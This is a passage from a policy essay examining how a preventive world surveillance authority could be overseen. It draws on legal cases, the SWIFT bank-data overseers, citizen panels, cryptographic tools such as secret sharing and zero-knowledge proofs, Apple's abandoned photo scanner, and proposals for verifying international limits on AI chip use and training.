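LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May Judge Reggie Walton, who had once presided over the secret surveillance court, ruled the dismissals unlawful. The board's statute did not expressly protect its members from removal, but Walton inferred that protection from the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). That summer the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, put his ruling on hold. The court reasoned that Congress must explicitly restrict the president's removal power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*.

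The court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's statute did explicitly let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the president. Within days the administration dismissed two members of the federal Election Assistance Commission and a third resigned, leaving the commission with no members. A White House official cited the Slaughter decision as authority for the dismissals, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*.

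The privacy board's case returned to the appeals court in November 2026. A lawyer for the two members argued that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The judges had not ruled when that report was published. A victory would come too late for Felten, whose time in office would have ended by January 2026 anyway, but LeBlanc's term lasts until January 2028.

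The dismissals do not prove that the administration wanted to hide any particular programme, since it was removing officials from many independent agencies at the time, but they had the same effect on oversight as if that had been the aim. The case shows that a legal guarantee of independence may give little protection if the courts later decide that the leader's power to dismiss people overrides it. A world charter would need to bar the authority's leaders from any part in choosing, paying or removing their overseers.

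### Overseers who can block a search

The bank-data agreement put overseers in the building where Treasury analysts work. SWIFT appoints most of them and the European Commission appoints at least one. The United States must agree to the Commission's choice and give that person a security clearance. Before running a search, an analyst must enter a reason for linking its subject to terrorism. The overseers can read the search and the reason as the analyst works, ask for more evidence and block the search. If they check a search afterwards, the Treasury does not pass on the results until they finish.

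Between December 2018 and November 2021 the overseers checked all 29,807 searches, most in real time and the rest within a working day. They questioned 697 and blocked 114, or about one search in 260. Every blocked search had terms that were too broad. Like the secret court's rare refusals, this low rate could mean that analysts were careful because someone was checking, or that the overseers were lenient.

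The EU's review team examined 20 searches picked at random from the logs and found no violations. But a sample of 20 can rule out only widespread abuse. If 10 per cent of all the searches had broken the rules, there would still have been a 12 per cent chance of finding 20 clean ones. The team also had to accept that some details of the sampled searches were secret, and the Treasury read its report before publication to remove sensitive material.

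This is still much better evidence of restraint than exists for most surveillance programmes. The overseers had advantages that the American privacy board lacked. They saw every search and could stop one without persuading a president or a legislature, and the agency they watched did not appoint them. SWIFT also had a commercial reason to appoint strict overseers, since its customers are banks that want their payments kept private. A world authority that owned its sensors would have no outside supplier with a similar reason to appoint strict overseers.

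The overseers in the Treasury see only the searches that analysts make through the official system, so they would have had no way to know if the NSA was also tapping SWIFT's traffic directly. Documents from Snowden suggested in 2013 that it had been. The European Parliament asked the Commission to suspend the agreement, but the Commission held talks with the US government, said it had found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement in force.

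The overseers also had no power to question the programme's purpose. They could stop an analyst from looking up a tax evader, but they could not decide whether the hunt for terrorist money justified collecting so many payment records. The privacy board did consider whether the phone records programme was justified, and its conclusion helped to end that programme. A world authority would need some overseers to enforce a programme's purpose and others to judge whether that purpose justifies the surveillance.

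The authority would also need many overseers. If four overseers had shared the bank-data searches equally, each would have checked about ten per working day. At that rate, an authority whose software raised two million false alarms a day would need about 200,000 overseers on duty.

### A panel of 100 citizens

In note 43 of his paper, Bostrom suggests a scheme that could ease the shortage of overseers. When software flags a clip from someone's freedom tag, it would remove identifying details and send the clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would have a duty to watch it and vote on whether it deserved further investigation. If at least 10 per cent voted yes, the authorities would receive the original, with the person's identity. Officials could not watch a clip on their own initiative, and a leader who wanted to spy on a rival would have to persuade a different group of strangers each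 time.

Bostrom describes the idea in one sentence and doesn't calculate how many innocent clips would get through. Suppose each citizen has a 5 per cent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, and that they vote independently. On average, five of the 100 will vote to forward it, and the chance that ten or more will, which is enough to send it to the authorities, is about 2.8 per cent. If the software flagged one innocent clip a year for each of eight billion people, the panels would send about 225 million a year to the authorities. With one false alarm per person every ten years, the rate used earlier for the Panopticon, they would send about 22 million a year.

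The result depends heavily on how suspicious people are.

| Chance that one citizen finds an innocent clip suspicious | Innocent clips forwarded | Number per year, at one clip per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.003 per cent | About 270,000 |
| 5 per cent | 2.8 per cent | About 225 million |
| 10 per cent | 55 per cent | About 4.4 billion |

A terrorist attack could easily double the public's suspicion for a few months. If suspicion rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the panels would go from stopping nearly all innocent clips to forwarding more than half of them, just when officials were most eager to search.

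The low threshold also gives power to hostile minorities. Suppose a tenth of the public votes to forward every clip of people from a disliked religion, while everyone else still has a 5 per cent chance of finding a clip suspicious. About 93 per cent of the innocent clips of these people would then reach the authorities. Blurring faces would not prevent this, because clothing, language or a prayer could reveal a person's religion. Under this rule, an intolerant tenth of the population would be enough to cause the harm Bostrom feared from an intolerant majority.

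Raising the threshold to 20 votes would reduce that 93 per cent to about 8 per cent and stop almost all the innocent clips that panels would have forwarded out of ordinary suspicion alone. But panels would also miss more real attacks, because someone growing a deadly pathogen may look like anyone else handling flasks. If only 15 per cent of citizens recognised the danger, panels would forward about 94 per cent of such clips with a threshold of 10 votes, but only about 11 per cent with a threshold of 20. Panels of biologists would catch more of them, but would not be a random sample of the public.

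Nobody seems to have tried such panels. The nearest trial was probably a Texas scheme that streamed live video from cameras on the Mexican border and asked volunteers to report suspicious activity. In 2010 the *Texas Tribune* reported that the scheme had cost about $4 million in two years and led to 26 arrests. Its viewers chose to take part and had no vote, so it is weak evidence of how well a random panel would judge. But its results suggest that watching strangers on video rarely produces useful leads.

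Citizens might be more useful as a check on the overseers. A panel of citizens could review a random sample of officials' past searches and publish the share it found unjustified. It would need to view thousands of clips instead of billions. If a tenth of its members were hostile, they could distort its findings, but that would not expose anyone to the police.

### Vetoes, money and an off switch

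All these designs need someone to stop the authority from ignoring the judges, dismissing the overseers or rewriting the charter. Voters, and sometimes foreign partners, can do this to a national government. For a world government, the most plausible candidates are large blocs of states that keep control of some resource the authority needs.

The EU won safeguards in the bank-data agreement because it controlled servers that the US Treasury needed. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT stored copies of all its messages in both Europe and the United States, so the Treasury could get European payment records from the American servers. In January 2010, SWIFT began keeping European messages out of the United States. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement on access the next month by 378 votes to 196, then accepted a revised one in July that added Europol's checks and the Commission's overseer.

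EU institutions have used access to personal data in the same way. In 2015 and 2020 the Court of Justice struck down agreements that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States, because it found that American surveillance law protected Europeans too little. After the second ruling the US government created a court to review complaints from abroad. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that, after the Slaughter decision, European data protection authorities asked the Commission to examine whether the current agreement was still valid, because it assumes that the FTC is independent. Their letter did not suspend the agreement, and the Commission has an interest in preserving it, since it negotiated a replacement each time the court struck one down.

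A world authority could face a formal version of this pressure if its charter let blocs veto new powers or suspend existing ones. The founders would have to decide how many blocs must agree. Suppose there are five blocs that decide independently, and in any year each has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to suspend the monitoring for a bad reason, such as to win a trade dispute. If the authority becomes abusive, each bloc has a 50 per cent chance of trying to stop it. That chance falls to 20 per cent if the authority has first used its files to intimidate the blocs' leaders. These figures are invented.

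| Blocs needed to suspend monitoring | Suspended for a bad reason in a given year | Abuse stopped | Abuse stopped after intimidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 per cent | 97 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Two | 2 per cent | 81 per cent | 26 per cent |

If any bloc can order a shutdown alone, the world loses its protection for a bad reason about once every four or five years. If two must agree, these shutdowns become rare, but an authority that intimidates the blocs can usually continue its abuse. The blocs' leaders would therefore need protection from the authority's surveillance, but they are also among the people best placed to hide a weapons programme. Blocs also protect their own interests, so a veto does not help a religious minority that every bloc dislikes.

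Legislatures often use a milder power, control of the budget. In September 2003 the US Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to search many databases at once for signs of terrorism. But a classified part of the same law allowed some of the research to continue for use against foreigners, and *National Journal* reported in 2006 that important parts had moved to a research office at the NSA. A cut would work only if the blocs could see the whole budget and the authority had no income of its own. If the authority charged fees for DNA synthesis licences, for example, it could keep operating after the blocs stopped funding it.

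The last safeguard is a shutdown mechanism that the authority cannot remove. Section 702 showed why repealing a law is not enough. It also matters who controls the shutdown. In 2013 the European Parliament wanted to suspend the SWIFT agreement, but only the Commission could propose it. In a stronger design, sensors and databases would stop working unless the blocs renewed their permission every few months. The blocs would have to host essential equipment on their own territory and keep enough police or soldiers to defend it, and the charter would have to forbid any change to the shutdown mechanism without their consent.

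Even then, the authority might secretly copy the data or build a second network. The blocs might also be afraid to use the switch, because turning off the search for pathogens could kill far more people than the abuse they wanted to end. They would be more willing to use a switch that worked in stages, cutting off recordings of people first, then files on individuals, and the register of DNA orders last. This would work if the danger came from DNA orders, but not for "easy nukes", where the recordings of people are the protection.

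## Can technology limit what the watcher sees?

Judges, overseers and vetoes restrain officials who can already reach the data. Another approach is to build the system so that officials never see most of the data. Bostrom hoped that structured transparency could do this, but he did not explain how.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may know what, when, and how they may use the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example, because the public learns the result but not how anyone voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog lets its handler learn whether a suitcase contains explosives, but nothing else about its contents.

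Most surveillance is less precise. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. It is also hard to share one fact without sharing others. A video that shows whether a suspect was in a street also shows everyone else who was there. An overseer who checks for misuse usually has to see the data, and could then misuse it too. Trask and colleagues argue that newer cryptography can greatly reduce the last two problems, though they accept that nobody can fully prevent copying.

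### Computing on hidden data

Suppose a health authority wants to know how many vials of a toxin three laboratories hold in total, but each laboratory wants to keep its own stock secret. The laboratories hold 4, 7 and 2 vials. Each one picks two random numbers that add up to its count, then sends one to a computer in Geneva and the other to a computer in Nairobi.

| Laboratory's stock | Sent to Geneva | Sent to Nairobi |
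|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −5 | 7 |
| Total: 13 | 8 | 5 |

The computers publish their totals, 8 and 5, which add up to the right answer, 13. Neither computer receives any laboratory's stock figure, although their operators could work it out if they secretly combined their data. This is a simple case of secure multi-party computation. In principle, more elaborate versions can carry out any calculation, such as comparing an order for DNA with a list of dangerous pathogens.

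Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer do similar work. The owner encrypts the data, the computer calculates with the encrypted version, and only someone with the key can read the answer. This takes a great deal of computing power even for simple tasks. Multi-party computation needs less, but the computers have to exchange many more messages. In 2020 Trask and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use.

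The answers can also reveal secrets. Anyone who learns the total for three laboratories and the total for two of them can work out the third's figure by subtraction. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding small random errors to published figures, which limits what they reveal about any one person. It protects groups much less. The tables that helped the US Army find Japanese American neighbourhoods in 1942 would have been nearly as useful if each count had been wrong by two or three.

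### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

A doorman who checks a driving licence needs to know only that the customer is old enough, but it also shows her name and address. With a zero-knowledge proof, she could prove that the licensing office had recorded her as an adult without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind man who thinks they are identical. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. A woman who can see the colours tells him whether he swapped them. If she were bluffing, she would have a 50 per cent chance of being right each time and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

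Similar methods could let an auditor confirm that an agency's computers had run only approved searches, without learning whom the agency had searched for. The overseers of the bank-data agreement, by contrast, had to read every search.

### Splitting a key among seven custodians

An authority could also encrypt its recordings and divide the key, so that several custodians must agree before anyone can open a file. The usual method gives each custodian a point on a line or curve. Suppose the key is the number 7. A programmer draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step, then gives three custodians its heights after one, two and three steps: 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can redraw the line and find where it starts. One custodian alone can't, because lines with any starting height could pass through a single point. To require five custodians, the programmer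 uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

Suppose that any five of seven custodians can open a file, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being captured by a corrupt leader, who can then make them agree to anything. If these chances are independent, the leader captures at least five with a probability of about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,700. But if there is also a 2 per cent chance of a single political event, such as a coup, that lets the leader capture all seven, the risk of misuse rises to about 2 per cent, more than 100 times as high.

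The table compares different thresholds. Its last column assumes that each custodian also has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when the authority makes a legitimate request.

| Custodians needed, out of seven | Misuse if captures are independent | Misuse with the 2 per cent event added | Legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.6 per cent | 4.5 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
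| Five | 0.02 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Seven | 0.00001 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 52 per cent |

Raising the threshold from five to seven barely reduces the risk from the coup, and it blocks more than half of the legitimate requests. The protection depends on the custodians' independence, which mathematics cannot create. Custodians in rival countries would be hard to capture together. But a world government might appoint and pay all seven. It might also supply their computers, so that one software flaw could expose every share of the key. It might even hold files that could be used to blackmail them. If blackmail raised each custodian's chance of capture to 50 per cent, the chance of capturing at least five would be about 23 per cent, even without a coup.

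### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Arms inspectors need proofs that don't reveal secrets. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, past treaties limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads because governments had no reliable way to verify that a country was dismantling its warheads. An inspector who measured a warhead closely enough to know it was real might also learn how to build one. Engineers have tried having a computer take the measurements and display only "valid" or "invalid". But the warhead's owner could rig the computer to approve a fake, and the inspector could rig it to leak the design.

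Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a way to verify a warhead without ever recording its secret design. A beam of neutrons passes through an object and makes bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so fewer bubbles form behind them. Before the inspection, the owner privately loads each detector with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would block. If the inspected object is genuine, the beam adds the rest and every detector ends up with about the same number, roughly 1,200 in the experiment. The inspector sees the same even pattern the beam would produce with no object in its path. A fake leaves some detectors with too many or too few bubbles.

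The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. One of the objects is a reference warhead that the inspector already trusts, perhaps because she chose it from a missile on active duty. Suppose the owner presents nine fakes alongside the reference, with nine sets of detectors loaded for fakes and one for a real warhead. The sets all land behind the right objects only one time in ten. If the test also misses a tenth of mismatches, the owner escapes detection 19 per cent of the time. Three independent rounds would reduce that to about 0.7 per cent.

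The experiment tested small cubes of aluminium and steel, not warheads, from one angle. The method passed the matching arrangement and clearly detected three of the four altered ones. The result was less certain for the fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. No system of this kind is ready for a treaty. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* proposes calculating with encrypted measurements instead, and reports that decades of research have not fully settled on a protocol.

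Warhead inspection is also an unusually favourable case. The inspector always checks whether one object matches another. Her government and the owner's are rivals, and either can withdraw if the other tampers with the equipment. A preventive world government would be looking for weapons that nobody had built before, and the people it watched could not withdraw.

### Contact tracing without a central record

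In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a design for covid-19 apps that gave governments very little data to misuse. Each phone broadcast a random-looking code that changed every few minutes, and stored the codes it received from other phones for about two weeks. People who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their own codes. The other phones downloaded those keys, checked privately whether they had received any matching codes, and warned their owners if they had.

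The central server held keys that infected people had shared, but no record of whom they had met. Unlike Singapore's health ministry with TraceTogether, a ministry using this design had no contact logs to give the police. Police could still have seized a phone, but they could not have searched a whole population's contacts at once.

The design had flaws in practice. In 2021 researchers found that Android phones also copied the codes into a system log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google changed the software. Health officials also could not use the app to map an outbreak, as they had wanted to.

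Some governments preferred a central database. Britain tested a contact-tracing app that used one in May 2020 and dropped it the next month, partly because Apple's limits on Bluetooth stopped it from working reliably on iPhones. Apple and Google had in effect imposed a privacy rule on governments. A world government that licensed phone makers could order them to remove such a rule.

A contact-tracing app can keep nearly all its data on the phone because the person it needs to warn is the phone's owner. A system meant to stop bomb-makers has to alert the authority instead, so some information must leave the phone of someone who wants to stay hidden.

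### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple tried to solve this harder problem in August 2021, when it proposed to search iPhone users' photos for known images of child sexual abuse. Many companies already searched photos on their own servers. Apple planned to do part of the search on the phone, and only for photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service.

The search relied on hashes, short digital fingerprints that stay the same if someone resizes a picture. Child protection organisations would supply hashes of known abuse images, and Apple would use only those supplied by organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions. The phone would compare each photo's hash with a disguised copy of the list and upload the encrypted result with the photo. The comparison used private set intersection, which finds what two lists have in common and hides everything else. According to Apple's *Expanded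 Protections for Children Technology Summary*, the company would learn nothing about hashes that did not match, and the phone's owner would not learn whether any had matched.

Apple could not have read an isolated match either. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that this version of the method reveals the overlap only when it exceeds a threshold, which Apple set at thirty photos. Each match in effect supplied one share of a key, like the custodians' shares. Above the threshold, Apple could open low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Its servers would check these copies with another kind of hash, and an employee would look at them before anyone contacted the authorities. Benny Pinkas, a cryptographer whose *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection* Apple published, attested that the system could not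 reveal anything about a user's other photos.

Two months later, fourteen security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern encryption, published a critique called *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They acknowledged that Apple had used some of the best talent in the field. Their main concern was that the scanner would work equally well with a different list of images. A government that wanted to find dissidents would only need someone to add pictures of protest leaders.

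The two-jurisdiction rule offered some protection, but friendly governments could get around it together. The researchers asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus jointly submitted a list. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Apple could also have lowered the threshold of thirty, or extended the search to photos that never left the phone.

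Outsiders would have struggled to notice a change to the list, because most people cannot legally possess the images behind it. Even an authorised inspector might have missed one. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker could subtly alter a real abuse image until its hash matched that of a photo of the Tiananmen protests. The inspector would see an abuse image, while phones worldwide searched for the protest photo.

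The scanner might also have missed the people it was meant to catch. The critique cites an experiment in which researchers got 99.9 per cent of the images they tried past similar scanners by making almost invisible changes. Less than two days after Apple's hashing code was published, others had created harmless pictures that produced false matches. A person making a pathogen would have at least as strong a reason to disguise a DNA order.

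Abelson and colleagues also see a benefit in the cost of older methods, because it forces the police to choose their targets. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. At Bostrom's figure of $140 per person per year, the same money would pay for watching 850 people for a year.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and later scrapped it, as *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* records. In 2023 the company explained that scanning for one kind of material could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued. The scanner was never used, so nobody knows whether governments would have forced Apple to widen the list. One discouraging precedent is Green Dam, software that China required on new computers in 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned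 spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities.

### Who controls the list, the updates and the hardware?

Cryptography can restrict what a system computes, but people still have to choose the targets, write the software updates and make the hardware. Any of them can change what the system does without breaking any encryption.

Police and spies have used updates and equipment in this way. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, an encrypted messaging service popular with drug dealers, by sending its users a doctored update. For decades, American and German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and read much of what its customers wrote. Inspecting a product may not reveal such tampering. Abelson and colleagues retell a story about Robert Morris, a chief scientist at the NSA, who was certain his agency could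 find any trap in a program of under 10,000 lines. James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories then hid some in a program of under 3,000 lines, and the NSA's elite team could not find them.

For a global register of DNA orders, the target list would be a set of dangerous sequences. Laboratories could submit encrypted orders, and the authority would learn only which ones matched. This would greatly help to prevent breaches and outside use, because an analyst or foreign spy who broke into the register would find little to read. But the authority could not publish the full list, since it would also be a guide to the most dangerous pathogens, so the public would have to trust whoever checked it. Custodians from several regions could approve each change, but they would need to be independent of one another.

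The tools would also do little to stop surveillance from expanding with authorisation or growing under the same purpose. Lawmakers could vote to add the sequences of illegal drugs to the search, and the encryption would protect the new search just as well as it had protected the old one.

"Easy nukes" would be harder still, because the authority could not list in advance every way of combining glass, metal and a battery. It would need an AI model that classified people's behaviour on video and learned new warning signs as they appeared. Nobody can inspect such a model the way they can inspect a list. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone who trains an image scanner can hide a function in it, such as one that reports any photo of a particular person as abuse. Designers of monitoring for AI chips face the same questions about who controls updates and hardware.

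### Tracing AI agents in China

A recent Chinese system divides its secrets between two government agencies. It deals with AI agents, which are programs that act for people, for example by buying goods or signing contracts. If an agent commits fraud, the victim needs a way to find the person behind it. Most companies in the field solve this by identifying every agent's owner to the platform it runs on. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the Chinese alternative in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They helped build it and expected it to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026.

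The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and issues a reference number for them. The State Information Center, a body under the national planning agency, receives the number without the name and links it to the person's agents. The ministry doesn't know which agents the person runs, so neither body can connect a name to an agent on its own. Shops and platforms learn only that a verified person runs the agent. To find out who that person is, a legal authority must order the centre to hand over the number and then order the ministry to identify its holder.

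This protects people well against companies, and against a thief or a dishonest official inside either agency, but not against the state, as he and his colleagues plainly say. Both agencies belong to the same government, which can compel both, and no technical barrier stops an improper order. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can combine the two logs to see the whole trace. The system does not notify the person traced. The centre is also technically able to cut off all of a person's agents, though its rules require a formal government request first.

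The builders considered splitting a key mathematically among several custodians. They accept that this would resist abuse better, but say that in practice the state would appoint the custodians. They call their technical constraints "necessary but not sufficient" and ask for an independent overseer with real powers, regular reviews with sunset clauses, and published counts of traces. They advise against building such a system at all if courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing, but decline to judge whether China's courts can. As with the split key, the protection still depends on the independence of the people who hold the parts.

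### The optimists

Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of the paper on structured transparency, is more hopeful in his 2020 essay *The Case for Privacy Optimism*. He argues that technology has eroded people's privacy from large institutions but has often increased their privacy from neighbours and relatives. In a small village, a neighbour might notice who visited the doctor or borrowed a forbidden book, whereas people today can read about an illness or a heresy alone. Garfinkel also expects software to let institutions learn what they need while fewer people look at personal data.

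The joint paper supports part of this case. Trask and colleagues argue that as the tools improve, organisations will find it harder to claim that they need a copy of people's data to provide a service. For example, an electricity company could use smart-meter readings to save energy without being able to tell which television channel a household watches. But they also warn that the tools are morally neutral. A system may perfectly enforce the flow of information its designers want, and that flow may be bad for everyone else.

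Hiding data from staff also makes it harder for them to notice abuse, because analysts who cannot read a dissident's file cannot tell that the authority is collecting files on dissidents. Even among the 40,000 officers in the earlier example, a leaker would be unlikely if each officer saw only anonymous alarms. An authority that adopted these tools would therefore need auditors who could check the target list.

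The physicist Michael Nielsen discusses Bostrom's proposal in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept ubiquitous surveillance, but he asks whether engineers could design a kind that increases liberty. This "provably beneficial surveillance", as he calls it, would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as those people have now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

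He is hopeful because Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German. In 2000, he would not have been surprised to hear that commercial surveillance would lead to abuses orders of magnitude worse than those he has seen. He doesn't deny that abuses happen, and he doesn't offer these organisations as models.

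The observation fairly challenges the view that large stores of data always lead to tyranny. But it is one man's impression rather than a count, and people often learn of secret abuses years later. The organisations he names also face courts, a foreign press and, in Apple's case, customers who can buy a different phone. A world government might face none of these.

Nielsen also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, seldom share the work among people with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because designers have barely tried some obvious improvements. A world authority could include oversight and shared work from the start. Competition would be harder to arrange, since he says surveillance tends naturally towards monopoly. Regions could run rival monitoring systems and check one another's results, but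 each would need enough access to find a hidden weapon, so people would have several watchers instead of one.

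## Would a regime for monitoring AI development stay narrow?

Large-scale AI training looks like the easiest to monitor, without surveilling people, of the dangers a preventive world government might guard against. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it on specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. The most capable models have needed thousands of these chips for months. An authority could therefore count chips in a few very large buildings and leave homes and ordinary computers alone.

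The chips also come from few suppliers. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Intelligence services could probably find centres a tenth of that size, but would struggle to find a group of fewer than 100 chips.

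### What inspectors would check

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that such an AI would kill everyone. Their draft treaty sets several compute thresholds and applies a rule to training that uses more computation than each one. Computation is measured in operations, or FLOP, so 10²² FLOP is 1 followed by 22 zeros.

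| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

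The ban would have covered many existing models. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively, as the draft allows.

Governments would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. They would send the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor how operators used the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would affect very few private individuals at first.

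Other proposals would also monitor the trade in chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that sellers of computing power check who their customers are, much as banks do. A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check reveals little else about the chip or its owner.

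Many of the more precise tools do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often take their place. But an inspector walking through a data centre may notice much more than a sensor built to detect one thing.

### What inspectors would learn

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how inspectors could check compliance while learning very little. They would need to establish that developers had described their work truthfully, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres were doing no other large-scale work, and that there were no hidden data centres.

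Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on certain data with certain code. Computers that both the company and its inspectors trust could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether the results nearly match the company's. Power meters could show whether the company's chips had done much more work than it declared. The model and data would stay inside a secure building, and only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave it.

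Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The technical layers still need much more research, and today's chips may be too insecure for the built-in security features. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The human layers could start sooner, but they involve questioning and spying on people.

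The RAND paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, and Baker and colleagues note that this narrow scope limits the potential for government overreach. They also warn that careless verification could "centralize information and power", and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Inspectors under MIRI's proposal would see much more. Before a training run between the two main thresholds, a developer would have to report all its training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all its data, which might include medical or bank records. The system would log their access, and they could not take data away. But the technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, unfiltered.

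Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on checking compliance for themselves, so two intelligence services would receive a register of every large chip cluster in the participating countries. This is the opposite of the one-way rule that UNMOVIC adopted after the spying in Iraq. The expectation may be realistic, but sharing the register would make it much easier to use the information for other purposes, and both services would still know what it contained if the treaty ended.

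### A guard beside each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to make AI chips enforce an agreement themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor", a second chip that sits between an AI chip and the rest of the world and can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof case protects both chips.

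The processor could prove what the AI chip had done, for example that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. It could also enforce rules by stopping the chip from doing forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare agreements of both kinds. Under an agreement based on proof, governments would respond to violations by imposing sanctions or abandoning the agreement. Under one based on enforcement, a government that changed its mind could not quickly remove the restrictions on its existing chips.

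Aarne and Petrie accept that a global system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse in many ways". They recommend limiting it by law to genuine threats to international security and keeping its enforcement powers out of personal devices. They also argue that the mechanism would allow "only... deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance", and that the chip's user would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand.

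This would improve on secret programmes such as the NSA's collection of call records, because a flexHEG that worked as designed could not send a proof without its user knowing. An official who wanted to search a company's data for a dissident would have to ask the company first.

The freedom to refuse offers less protection if refusing has serious consequences. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear inspection. A government could also make the proof a condition of using the chip. One version of the flexHEG design would require an operating licence for each device, and Aarne and Petrie warn that this would give governments substantially more power over individual users. A company that refused an improper request might then lose its licence and its business.

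### Who could change the rules?

Under Aarne and Petrie's basic design for enforced rules, chips would accept new rules only if every member of a group of "approvers" had signed them. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and any one of them could veto a change. This would help stop one government from using the system against its rivals. But like the blocs' vetoes discussed earlier, it would not protect people whom all the approvers wanted to control, such as users of AI models that help evade censorship.

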